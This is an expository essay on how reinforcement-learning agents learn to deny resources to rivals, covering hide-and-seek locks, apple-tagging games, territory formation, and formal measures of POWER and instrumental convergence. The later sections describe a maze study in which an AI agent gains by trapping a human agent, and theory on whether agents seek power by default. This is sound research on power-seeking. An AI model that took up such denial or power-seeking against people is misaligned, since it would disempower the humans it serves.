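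Both kinds of agent had the same rules and the same reward for winning, so the difference probably comes from their bodies. A humanoid that runs into its opponent may well fall over too, while an ant on four legs is much more stable. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues observe that in Sumo an untrained humanoid can't stand up, but an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent.

There is one complication. Because the reward for winning is sparse, Bansal and colleagues began training with a shaped reward and gradually replaced it:

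r_t = α_t · s_t + (1 − α_t) · [t = T] · R

Here s_t is the shaped reward at step t and R is the reward for the result. The bracket equals 1 at the final step T and 0 before it, and α_t falls steadily to zero. The shaped reward typically affected only the first 10–15% of training. In You Shall Not Pass, it directly rewarded the blocker for keeping its opponent far from the goal. In Run to Goal, it rewarded agents for moving forward and staying upright, with no bonus for interference. It also penalized hard contact, with a coefficient a thousand times larger for ants than for humanoids. The shaped reward therefore can't easily explain why it was the ants that toppled each other.

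More recent work suggests that an agent's body also affects whether it can interfere with opponents. In *CompetEvo* (2024), the agents' bodies evolved along with their behaviour in contests of this kind. Some agents developed heavy front legs and threw themselves forward to gain speed, which only made them better at racing. Others developed limbs strong enough to turn their opponents over with something like a wrestling move, a form of interference that the original body might not have managed.

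An agent can win a blocking game without blocking. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained new opponents against fixed, already trained agents in these games. In You Shall Not Pass, the new opponent often won without ever standing up. It lay in positions that the runner's policy handled badly, so the runner acted poorly and lost. This incapacitates a rival without touching it, but it relies on a weakness in that particular policy. Lying down couldn't work in Sumo, where an agent loses as soon as it falls.

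Drone racing offers an example outside simulation. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones to race each other, then flew the resulting policies on real drones. They report that overtaking and blocking emerged without being rewarded directly. A drone got 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. Before penalties for crashes and abrupt turns, leading throughout a six-gate lap was worth 110 points and trailing throughout was worth 30, so blocking could protect an 80-point advantage. This exclusion is mild and temporary because the leader can obstruct the route only while flying on it.

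### The cheapest way to stop a rival

The rules of each contest made some ways of stopping a rival much easier than others:

| Contest | Cheapest form of denial | Why it was cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Main hide-and-seek game | Locking the ramps | One action lasted for the whole game |
| Quadrant room | Exclusion, with the ramp shut inside | The hiders were going to close the room anyway |
| Food protection | Incapacitation | There were two frozen seekers and 50 scattered pellets |
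| Sims's cube | Moving or covering the cube | There was only one object, and it was easy to move |
| Run to Goal, ants | Blocking and toppling | Four legs made contact fairly safe |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | Usually none | A collision could bring down both runners |
| Drone race | Blocking the route | The leader was already in the way |

These are judgements based on the rules, because none of the researchers measured how much effort the alternatives would have taken. They lead to testable predictions. If the seekers in the food protection game could move during the preparation phase, trapping them should become rarer or take much longer to learn. If there were one pellet and ten seekers, the hiders should build a fort around the pellet. If they kept chasing ten mobile seekers into corners instead, that would suggest that effort doesn't determine their choice of strategy.

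Agents denied things to their rivals even without a lock action, but having one strongly influenced how they did it. When the hiders couldn't lock the ramp, they moved it behind a door. When the food was too spread out to fence off, they trapped the seekers instead. Agents generally left their rivals alone when interference was risky, as it was for the humanoid runners, and left the resource alone when controlling it took too much effort, as it did for the hiders with the largest food square.

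## Shutting rivals out when rewards are not opposed

In most of the contests described so far, the rules rewarded one side when the other failed, so hindering an opponent was already close to the goal. A more demanding test is a game that rewards each agent only for what it collects and lets everyone do well at once. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind built several such games around a supply of apples. The games have no boxes or locks, and an agent can hinder another mainly by tagging it, which earns no reward.

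### Apples, beams and scarcity

Gathering is the two-player apple game from the 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues. Hitting a rival twice with a beam tags it, which removes it from the game for a set time. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. The researchers varied this delay, which sets how scarce apples are, and how long a tagged player stays out.

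Each agent learned separately, using a neural network that estimated the return from each available action. It treated the other player as part of the environment and did not reason about what that player was learning. The researchers measured aggression by counting how often agents fired the beam while both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or tags lasted a long time, and less so where apples were plentiful or tags were short. These differences emerged early in training. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always increased.

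A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose the orchard yields f apples per step, a player can pick at most 0.5 apples per step, and two players share the yield equally. Tagging a rival takes 5 steps, during which the shooter picks nothing, and the rival then stays out for N steps. The shooter's net gain in apples is

N · [min(f, 0.5) − min(f/2, 0.5)] − 5 · min(f/2, 0.5)

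The first term is the extra harvest while the rival is away, and the second is the harvest lost while aiming.

| Orchard's yield per step | Net gain if the rival is out for 5 steps | Net gain if the rival is out for 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 apples | 0 | +2 |
| 0.8 apples | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.2 apples | −2.5 | −2.5 |

In the bottom row, the orchard yields more apples than two players can pick. A player then gains nothing by removing its rival, however long the rival stays away, and wastes the time it spends aiming. Leibo and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why agents did not learn to tag in their richest settings, where apples grew back faster than a single agent could collect them.

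The researchers also checked whether Gathering is a social dilemma. They took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short tags, and aggressive ones from agents trained with scarce apples and long tags. They matched these policies against each other and recorded the average returns. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both greed and fear give players reasons not to cooperate. The fruit game with the ladder has the same structure.

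Greed here is the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear is the risk that a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone. Tagging can therefore benefit even an agent that would have done better if neither player had a beam.

Mutual tagging can also leave both players without any reward. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version of the game in which two agents could tag each other in the same time step. The agents settled into doing this repeatedly and neither could collect rewards, so the researchers made simultaneous tagging impossible. If only one agent had stopped firing, it would presumably still have been tagged each time it returned, so it had little reason to stop.

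### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues then kept the rules of Gathering fixed and changed the agents. They made the same changes in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are that close. Cooperating means hunting together, and defecting means catching the prey without waiting for the other wolf. A lone hunter doesn't reduce its partner's ability to hunt, so this defection is not resource denial in the way that tagging is.

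| Change to the agents | Tagging in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Distant rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The benefit of a tag comes late, so the discount factor probably matters in Gathering for the same reason as in ramp locking. In the calculation above, tagging gained 2 apples when the yield was 0.2 and the rival stayed out for 25 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gain is worth about 1.6 apples when the shooter starts to aim. At 0.9 it is worth only 0.14, which an agent could easily miss among the other things that affect its harvest. When apples are abundant enough, tagging has no later benefit, so no discount factor helps.

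Agents that drew their training examples from a store of their last million steps tagged less than agents with the default store of 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other player helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps the agent aim it. If so, agents with the larger store tag less because tagging works less well against each other, not because they have become more cooperative.

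The researchers explain the effect of network size by the difficulty of each behaviour. A Gathering agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to tag that player it has to track a moving target, turn towards it and fire. A small network may learn to pick apples but not to aim. In Wolfpack the harder skill is cooperation, because a cooperating wolf has to take account of where its partner is, whereas a lone hunter only has to follow the prey. The larger network made the harder skill learnable in both games, which meant aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

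Predicting whether more capable agents will deny more requires knowing how hard each option is to carry out, as well as the payoffs. Someone might conclude from Gathering alone that they will deny more, and from Wolfpack alone that they will deny less. The payoffs do not settle the question, since the researchers found prisoner's dilemmas in both games.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared only two network sizes and did not vary the difficulty of aiming separately. A good test would be to use a beam that aims itself, which should remove most of the difference between small and large networks if the small ones lack the ability to aim.

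### An orchard that can run out

In Gathering, an apple always grows back, whatever the players do. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, removed this guarantee. Their commons game has 12 agents, each again rewarded only for its own apples. An empty spot regrows according to the number of apples within two squares of it:

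| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

If agents eat every apple in a patch, none grow back until the next episode. All the agents gain if they leave enough apples for the patch to recover, but if one agent holds back, another may eat what it left.

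A single hit puts an agent out for 25 steps. The game charges the shooter nothing except the time it spends chasing and aiming.

Perolat and colleagues tracked the group with several measures besides the total harvest. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. In a 1,000-step episode, it is about 500 if agents harvest steadily throughout and about 250 if they strip the orchard at an even pace in the first half. Peace is the average number of agents in play, which is 12 if no agent tags another.

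Training went through three phases. The first, which the researchers call naivety, lasted about 900 episodes. Agents started by moving at random, and apples stayed plentiful because the agents were not yet good at finding them. They gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also learned to tag each other with the beam less often, because tagging brought them no benefit at this stage.

In the second phase, from about episode 900 to 1,500, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they destroyed the orchard. At the worst point, no apples remained by the middle of a typical episode and none could grow. Each agent had learned to do what its reward encouraged, but this left each worse off, and the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random.

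The third phase, maturity, began when agents discovered that tagging a rival in a bare orchard left them an apple that the rival would have taken. They could rediscover the beam because they still acted at random on at least one step in ten, and one in eight of these random actions was a shot. Agents then learned to tag each other in situations where apples were less and less scarce, and the peace measure steadily fell. Meanwhile, the harvest and its sustainability rose until both slightly exceeded their levels at the start of training.

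Tagging restored the stock of apples by reducing how many agents were harvesting. If an agent plays for an average of u steps between 25-step time-outs, it is present for u/(u + 25) of the episode. With u = 75, an average of nine of the twelve agents are harvesting at any moment, and with u = 25, six are. Fewer harvesters leave more apples unpicked, and new apples grow faster when more remain. The agents had not learned to hold back for the sake of the group. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and trained again, agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

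The three phases form an autocurriculum in which the agents themselves created the scarcity that made denial worthwhile. Tagging was disappearing in episode 500 but common in episode 3,000. The rules and the beam were the same in both, but the other agents had become faster at emptying a patch.

In the commons game, tagging spread into richer conditions, which seems to conflict with Gathering, where abundance prevented it. The games' different regrowth rules may explain this. In Gathering, a rival that picks from a full orchard does no lasting damage, because each apple returns after the same delay. In the commons game, the rival's picking also slows the regrowth of nearby apples. An agent with a long enough horizon can therefore gain by removing the rival while apples are still plentiful, because this protects the future supply. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but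 a version of the commons game with a fixed regrowth delay would.

### Territory and inequality

To test whether agents would learn to exclude rivals rather than fight over apples at random, Perolat and colleagues gave the tagging beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and tag others to keep them out. It collected more apples than the other agents although it covered less ground.

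The eleven agents without a beam generally exhausted the apples on the rest of the map, while the owner usually kept a healthy stock inside its territory. The owner has more reason to leave an apple on the tree, because it can expect to collect both that apple and those that grow around it, whereas in open ground a rival will probably take the apple. In a separate experiment, a single agent on a small map also learned to harvest sustainably, and an owner that shuts out the others faces something close to that single-agent problem.

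This experiment shows that an agent with a large advantage can learn to hold a territory. It doesn't show that equals will, because the designers created the advantage. The researchers therefore returned the beam to all twelve agents and changed the map. They divided the orchard into four regions with walls and varied how easy each region was to defend. To measure how evenly the agents shared the harvest, they used

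E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N is the number of agents. Equal returns give E = 1. If one of twelve agents collected everything, E would be 1/12. If four agents each monopolised an equally rich region and the other eight got nothing, it would be 1/3.

Inequality was greater where regions had a single entrance, which one agent with a beam can cover. The researchers then asked whether the same agent stayed ahead. For each map, they picked out the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward through the rest of training:

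| Map | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | Present, but passed |
| One entrance to each region, with apples denser in one region | Lasted |
| Three entrances to each region | None |
| No interior walls | None |

The first agent to learn exclusion could take most of the rewards for a long time, according to the paper's main text. The supplement compares the two single-entrance maps. The leader's advantage eventually disappeared when the four regions were equally good, but the other agents never caught up when one region was richer.

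A likely reason is that on the equal map, agents that took longer to learn to defend an entrance could still find another region just as good. The unequal map had only one best region, and the agent that held it could tag anyone who tried to enter. However, choosing the leader by its early results exaggerates how much an advantage fades, because some early leaders will have been lucky. This makes the fading on the equal map harder to interpret, but it can't explain an advantage that lasts.

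Perolat and colleagues note that people also develop territories, both in lobster fisheries and in laboratory versions of the commons game. The resemblance is suggestive, but these agents could not agree on who uses which area, as fishers can.

### More tagging than the group needs

Tagging saved the orchard, and Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to examine whether the agents had found a good solution. The diagram reduces the game to a single choice. Each player adopts a trained policy that either tags or doesn't, and keeps it for the whole episode.

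The horizontal axis shows the number of other players who don't tag. One curve shows a player's average return from tagging, and a second shows the average return from not tagging. Comparing the curves at any point shows which policy gives a higher average return when that many others don't tag.

Late in training, after 3,000 episodes, a player collected more apples by tagging, whatever the others did. The only Nash equilibrium was therefore for all twelve to tag. But the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. From there, any non-tagger could collect more by switching to tagging, but the group would collect less.

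A mixture probably does best because five taggers are enough to limit the number of harvesters, and more taggers mostly waste time. They spend steps aiming and remove agents that the orchard could have supported. Denial in this game helps the group up to a point, but the individual rewards push the agents past it.

The effect of non-taggers on the other players also changed during training. After 500 episodes, switching a player from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's returns, because it added another harvester. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, another switch still lowered the other non-taggers' returns but raised those of the remaining taggers, who faced fewer beams and had more easy targets.

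The equilibrium is for this reduced game, in which players choose between only two policies. An agent that tagged only intruders, or only agents that had tagged it first, might do better than with either policy. The diagram doesn't rule this out, although the agents did not learn such a policy in training.

### Later games with the same ingredients

DeepMind researchers later adapted the commons game for Melting Pot, a set of games for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) report that agents inside a walled region had reliably learned to tag intruders coming down the corridor, and then to harvest sustainably. They added a version in which each region has two entrances and needs two defenders. Each defender has to rely on the other to guard the second entrance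 and not to overharvest.

This was very difficult for state-of-the-art agents at the time to learn. To have competent partners for the tests, the researchers trained some agents with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each of these agents then treated half the room as its own, so it again had only one entrance to defend.

In hide-and-seek, by contrast, pairs of hiders learned to seal a room together. The games differ in many ways, but one probably important difference is that hiders on a team received the same reward, so a hider lost nothing by letting a teammate share the fort. Joint exclusion seems harder for agents with separate rewards, as in the orchard, where a co-defender also competes for the apples.

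Agents could in principle avoid exclusion by taking turns in the defensible rooms, which might produce the same total harvest with less inequality. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) write that they had never seen agents learn this spontaneously. They also point out that their score would not reward turn-taking, because it is the average return of the tested agents and does not measure how equally they share the apples.

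Their open orchard also encourages agents to deny each other apples without using the beam. A lone agent has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, because the patch would never recover. When others are present, each agent has a reason to eat it before somebody else does. The agent that eats it gets one apple, and everyone, including that agent, loses the patch. Denial here is a side effect of acquisition, as when Red occupies a ladder that holds only one climber.

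Tagging by the ready-made opponents in Melting Pot is weaker evidence. In one scenario, Agapiou and colleagues used opponents that had received no bonus for tagging but had trained alongside agents that had. These opponents became quick to fire on anyone nearby, but the game's own reward may not have produced that behaviour by itself.

Other laboratories' games show similar patterns. *MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents, includes a game in which agents can eat food or kill each other to monopolise it. Trained agents first rushed to the food, then tried to kill one another when they came close. In the Survivor game of *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), killing another agent carried a small penalty. A population of 225 agents gathered food and left each other alone. When there were 630, those near the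 food still rushed to it, but those further away formed groups and attacked others.

The Survivor result extends the effect of scarcity to a game that directly penalises interference. It also suggests that scarcity depends on an agent's position, since agents close to the food had a better option than fighting, even in the same crowded world. However, the paper uses centralised training and interprets the attacks as increasing the group's reward, so this is less clearly a case of separate agents learning to serve their own interests.

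How far these behaviours would carry over to a new map is uncertain. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a six-player orchard game on between 1 and 10,000 layouts and tested them on 100 new ones. Agents trained on more layouts collected more apples on the new ones. The study measured rewards, not tagging, but it is a reason for caution about the territories described earlier, which developed in agents trained on a single map. Overharvesting, at least, seems widespread. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of language models in a related game, and every team also exhausted its orchard.

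### What denial required

In Gathering and the commons game, agents learned to tag each other out of play even though none was rewarded for another's loss, so opposed rewards are clearly not required. The requirement that the experiments support best is that a rival's presence must reduce the agent's own reward. Tagging did not develop in the richest version of Gathering, and it faded in the commons game while apples were plentiful and agents were unskilled at harvesting. The loss of reward can come later, as it does when a rival slows regrowth, so agents may still tag each other when apples are plentiful.

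The agent also needs a way to hinder its rival, and using it must help the agent more than it sets the agent back. The designers of these games supplied a tagging beam, just as the designers of hide-and-seek supplied the lock. Agents tagged rivals more when time-outs were longer, and keeping rivals out was practical in a region with one entrance but not in a region with three. This favours the weaker reading of such experiments, that denial depends on what the rules make easy. A defender of the strong reading can fairly answer that the beam was also available during the peaceful early phase of the commons game, and that agents began using it through learning alone.

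The agent's patience and the size of its network also affected how often it tagged, but the experiments do not establish a minimum of either below which tagging cannot occur. Any such minimum would depend on the game, since a slower target or a wider beam would make tagging easier to learn.

It is less clear whether agents would still shut rivals out if they had a better alternative. Perolat and colleagues point out that people usually manage shared resources by bargaining, building consensus or appealing to local officials, none of which their agents could do. An agent could not, for example, offer to stay out of another's patch in exchange for fewer harvesters in its own. An experiment could test this by letting agents trade access to regions or make commitments that the game enforces, then checking whether they still learn to tag when apples run short.

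## Why denial pays in a contest

The apple-gathering agents tagged a rival when its absence was worth more than the time spent aiming. The same trade-off applies to locks. Solving a small game by hand shows when denying a rival something is worth exactly as much as making progress oneself, and when it is worth less.

### A better position or a locked ladder

Red and Blue are back in the yard with the shed. Red moves first, while Blue is still outside the gate. Blue then comes in and takes either the ladder or the drainpipe onto the roof, whichever is better for Blue. The game is zero-sum, so the table gives only Red's payoff, and Blue's is the negative of it.

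| Red's first move | If Blue uses the ladder | If Blue uses the drainpipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Take a better position | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Lock the ladder | Impossible | 6 | 6 |

Blue picks the reply with the smallest number. Red's first move m is therefore worth

v(m) = min_b u(m, b)

where u(m, b) is Red's payoff and b runs over the replies that Blue still has. Taking a better position raises both numbers by 4. Locking the ladder changes neither number but strikes the lower one off Blue's list. In both cases Blue's best reply now leaves Red with 6 instead of 2, so both moves are worth 4. An agent that learns only from outcomes gets the same return from either.

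Locking a resource gains a player the difference between its payoff when the rival makes its best reply and its payoff when the rival makes its next best. Suppose a rope also hangs from the roof, and Red gets 3 when Blue uses it. Locking the ladder then raises Red's payoff only from 2 to 3, because Blue switches to the rope. Removing the rope while the ladder is free gains Red nothing, because Blue would use the ladder anyway. Similarly, the loose boxes in hide-and-seek did not harm the hiders until the seekers learned to surf on them.

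Zero-sum games also favour denial because, leaving aside what Red gives up to do it, taking a reply away from Blue can never make Red worse off. With fewer replies to choose from, Blue can't push Red's payoff any lower than before. This remains true if the players move at the same time and randomise. Red can therefore lock things safely without knowing what Blue will do.

### Changing one payoff

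Now suppose that Blue brings fruit up whenever it uses the ladder, and Red gets some of it. If Red makes no first move, its payoff when Blue uses the ladder is now x instead of 2, while Blue's payoff stays at −2. The payoffs no longer cancel out, so the game is mixed-motive. Blue still uses the ladder, since the drainpipe gives it −6. If locking takes t steps and each step costs Red 0.5, Red's net gain from the lock is

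6 − x − 0.5t

| Red's payoff x when Blue uses the ladder | Gain if locking took no time | When locking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the zero-sum game) | 4 | If it takes fewer than 8 steps |
| 5 | 1 | If it takes fewer than 2 steps |
| 7 | −1 | Never |

In the bottom row, the lock hurts both players, taking Red from 7 to 6 and Blue from −2 to −6. A better position would still be worth 4 to Red, so the two moves are no longer equivalent. They were equivalent in the zero-sum game because Blue's best reply was always the worst one for Red, which is not always true once the fruit is included.

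In a zero-sum game, the choice between improving one's own position and locking a resource can also depend on how long each takes. If reaching a better position takes six steps and locking takes one, locking comes out ahead by 2.5 in reward. Hiders had an extreme version of this advantage, since they gave up no reward while locking ramps in the preparation phase.

An agent may be able to deny a rival something but have no reason to. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) gives an example with two players. Each gets 3 by working undefended or 2 by working defended. A player can instead attack, which cuts an undefended partner's payoff to 0, but the attacker also gets 0, so a player who cares only about their own payoff would not attack.

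Li and Dennis measure one player's power over another as the most it could reduce the other's return by changing its action for a single step. Here that power is 3 against an undefended partner and 0 against a defended one. Defending reduces a player's return by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above one in three. Whether an attack benefits the attacker depends on the attacker's own payoffs, which this measure doesn't include.

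### POWER for one agent

In these examples we know what each player wants. A more ambitious question is whether resources are worth fighting over for agents with almost any goal. To study it, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced a formal measure called POWER in 2021, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out the definition in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In state s, with discount factor γ, an agent has

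POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function, V*_R is the return that the best policy for R would get from s, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose an agent stands in a hall with n doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best policy is to enter the room with the highest reward. The factor in front of the POWER formula cancels the discounting, so POWER is the average value of the highest of the n rewards, which is n / (n + 1).

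With one door this is 0.5, with two doors 0.67, and with ten doors 0.91. Locking one of two doors lowers it by about 0.17, while locking one of ten lowers it by less than 0.01. Like the lock on the ladder, a locked door does most harm to a rival that has few alternatives. However, POWER is an average over goals. A rival in a real contest has a particular goal, and if that goal is behind the locked door, the nine other doors may not help.

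### POWER for several agents

With rivals present, what an agent can achieve depends on what they do. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend the measure to this case. These are the forum names of Jacob Stavrianos and Turner. In their model, each player receives a goal at random and everyone then acts once, at the same time. Player i has

POWER_i(σ) = E[max_a f_i(t_i, a, σ_−i)]

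where t_i is the player's goal, σ_−i stands for the strategies of all the other players, and f_i is the expected reward from action a. In words, this is the most that player i could get on average, if everyone else carried on as they are. A player whose teammates follow its every order has the maximum POWER, and one whose teammates sabotage it has the minimum.

Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Zero-sum games are the case where c = 0. In any constant-sum game,

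Σᵢ POWER_i(σ) ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. A player's best possible response earns at least as much as what it actually does. What the players actually earn adds up to c, so what they could earn adds up to c or more. Any excess is the sum of what each player loses by not responding as well as it could.

A small hiding game shows the effect. Red hides in the shed or behind a wall, and Blue searches one of the two places. Blue gets 1 if it finds Red, and otherwise Red gets 1, so c = 1.

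| Red hides in the shed | Blue searches the shed | Red's POWER | Blue's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% of the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the top row, Red loses every game but has a POWER of 1, because it would win every game if it moved to the wall. When Red stops favouring the shed between the second and third rows, its own POWER stays at 0.5, but Blue's falls from 0.8 to 0.5. In general, better play removes mistakes that others could have exploited, but doesn't raise the player's own POWER.

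### Testing the premises

The theorem compares strategies within one game and has no separate term for a lock. To apply it to hide-and-seek, we can treat each team as one player and compare two positions, one with the ramps loose and one with them locked. Both positions are zero-sum. If the teams are at equilibrium in each, with each team responding as well as possible to the other, their POWERs add up to zero in both positions, so any POWER the seekers lose when the ramps are locked goes to the hiders. This isn't guaranteed away from equilibrium, and the real agents were probably not at equilibrium, since the hiders' reward was still falling after they had learned to lock the boxes.

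The most important premise is that the players' rewards add up to a constant total. midco and TurnTrout suggest a wider principle of "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. When a reader asked whether this holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos replied that it was a conjecture. For players with identical rewards, midco and TurnTrout expect the opposite, with everyone having as much POWER as in their best case. But players can have less than that if they settle on a worse outcome. Suppose two partners each get 2 if both choose the front gate, 1 if both choose the back gate, and 0 if they split up. If both choose the back gate, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1 although 2 was possible.

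The definition also holds the other players' strategies fixed, which leaves out threats and commitments. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options but forces the other to swerve. Turner considers this a real form of power that the theorem doesn't cover. Here, removing one's own option works better than removing the rival's.

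In the comments on the article, adamShimi objected that the theorem only formalizes the obvious fact that a better player in a zero-sum game leaves less for the others. The direction of the effect is obvious. But Turner replied that he had expected the total POWER in a constant-sum game to be constant however people played, and the theorem shows that it isn't. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because either would win by playing perfectly against the other's current play. adamShimi then acknowledged that he had missed this point on his first reading, and became somewhat more positive about the result.

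Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, was troubled that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that this would hide a real change, because the shares would always add up to a constant.

The theorem therefore adds an exact minimum for the total and an exact account of the excess. It also fits with the fact that contests over a resource can start late, since players who miss most of their opportunities have less reason to guard against each other. But it adds little to the table with the ladder in explaining why hiders lock ramps. The table already shows why locking is advantageous, and the theorem can't be used to predict which form of denial an agent will find.

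### Two agents with unrelated goals

Between opposed and identical goals lies the case where the agents' goals have nothing to do with each other. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied it by computing POWER in a small maze with 31 open cells. One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI that learns much faster. The experiment had three steps:

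1. The researchers drew random reward functions for H and found the best policy for each, while A moved at random.
2. They froze H's policies and found the best policy for A against each of them, giving A reward functions unrelated to H's.
3. They calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions.

For H, the formula is

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

where V_H is what H's frozen policy earns once A has adapted to it. The formula for A has the same form. H's POWER here is therefore not the most H could achieve, as it was in the earlier definitions, but what it gets from a policy that it learned before A became a threat.

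The main measure is the correlation between the two agents' POWERs over all combinations of positions. A negative value means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. The researchers call this instrumental misalignment, because it concerns the usefulness of positions and not the goals themselves. They first let the agents share a cell and then forbade it:

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
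|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the goals were unrelated. Forbidding the agents to share a cell made their interests more opposed when they were far-sighted but less opposed when they were short-sighted.

Short-sighted agents care mostly about their next few moves, and under the no-sharing rule each loses options when the other is right beside it. In one position with the agents side by side in a corridor, the rule lowered H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 because A now blocked its way. The agents therefore had a common interest in keeping apart.

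The rule let far-sighted agents trap an opponent. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner. A's POWER was highest when H was inside the corridor and A was close enough to block the exit, and H's POWER was much lower there than in nearby cells. Harris and simonsdsuo report that this advantage appeared rather abruptly at some discount factor above 0.9, though they don't show the data. Ramp locking also depends on giving distant rewards enough weight.

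The agents' goals are unrelated only in the sense that they are statistically independent. Each agent still has a stake in where the other one is, because Harris and simonsdsuo gave each agent a separate random reward for every combination of the two positions. For example, H's goal might be to stand in the north corner while A stands by the door. When A moves, the rewards for the cells around H change for H, and H's moves change A's rewards in the same way.

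When agents can share a cell, the correlation between their POWERs arises entirely because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be exactly zero. This shared dependence may also explain why trapping H is so useful to A. By keeping H in a corridor, A controls both of the positions that determine its reward. A follow-up experiment could tie each agent's reward to its own cell while still preventing agents from sharing one. Any remaining opposition would then come from competition for space.

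The set-up also favours A in a way that self-play doesn't, because A adapts to H but H never adapts to A. In hide-and-seek, seekers that had been shut out by the hiders could learn a new way in, whereas H keeps walking into the corridor. The results also describe the value of positions, not how often A traps H. Harris and simonsdsuo present their findings as existence proofs from a few examples rather than a systematic study.

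### What follows for trained agents

Even if POWER is useful for most goals, agents that seek it need not deny it to others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings but are so meek that each would go along with any suggestion. Each could therefore bring about any order, so everyone has complete power at once. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open when disempowering others is useful for most goals.

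Tarsney defines power by the probabilities an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all of these choices without information about the agent's goals.

One version of his proof has four possible outcomes. An agent can rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

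| What the agent values | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome at 1, three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Ruling out an outcome resembles denial, such as locking up the one tool Blue could use to cause a bad outcome, while making an outcome more likely resembles acquisition. On this reading, an agent satisfied with most outcomes has more reason to deny, and an agent that wants one particular thing has more reason to acquire. Neither strategy is the default for agents in general.

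Tarsney's result matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. It matters more in a world of many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other opportunities. The hiders have every object in the arena to themselves for 96 steps, so they are closer to the first situation than most agents are likely to be.

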